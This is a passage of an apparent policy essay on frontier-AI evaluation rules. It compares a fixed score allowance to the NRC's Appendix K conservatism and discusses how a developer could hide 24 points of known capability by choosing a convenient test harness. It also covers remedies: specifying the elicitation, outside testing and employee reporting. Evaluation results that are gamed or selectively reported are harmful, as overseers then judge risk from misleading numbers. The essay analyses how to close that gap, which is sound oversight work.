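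But a fixed AI allowance is harder to check than the 102% power assumption in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix K to Part 50*. An inspector can check that assumption by looking up the licensed power and multiplying. A rule that adds 30 points to a test score starts from a number that depends on how hard the developer tried to raise it. In the example with three harnesses, the company passed the fixed-margin rule while hiding 24 points of ability it knew about.

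Appendix K also needed independent checks, even though it was meant to be conservative. It allowed analysts to use the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, a formula for how quickly hot cladding loses heat to steam and water. Later research showed that the formula overestimated the cooling under some conditions and could therefore underestimate the cladding's temperature.

The NRC removed the formula from the approved list but let owners keep using it in existing models. It had checked those models against its own realistic codes and found that they were still very conservative overall. The permission would end if an owner changed a model in ways that lowered the calculated temperature by 50 °F or more.

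Both methods need someone outside the company to run tests. Where outsiders can only read reports, a fixed allowance is the better default, but only if the rule also specifies the elicitation. The rule could name the harnesses and token budget, set a minimum amount of work, and require the developer to report the highest score from any internal run. The company in the example could then no longer pass by choosing a convenient harness and would have to break the rule.

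Employees might also notice and report a missing result. Anthropic says it shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, accepts anonymous reports of violations, and does not use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Engineers who know about the result could then speak up, but they would have to recognize that it was missing and be willing to challenge their employer.
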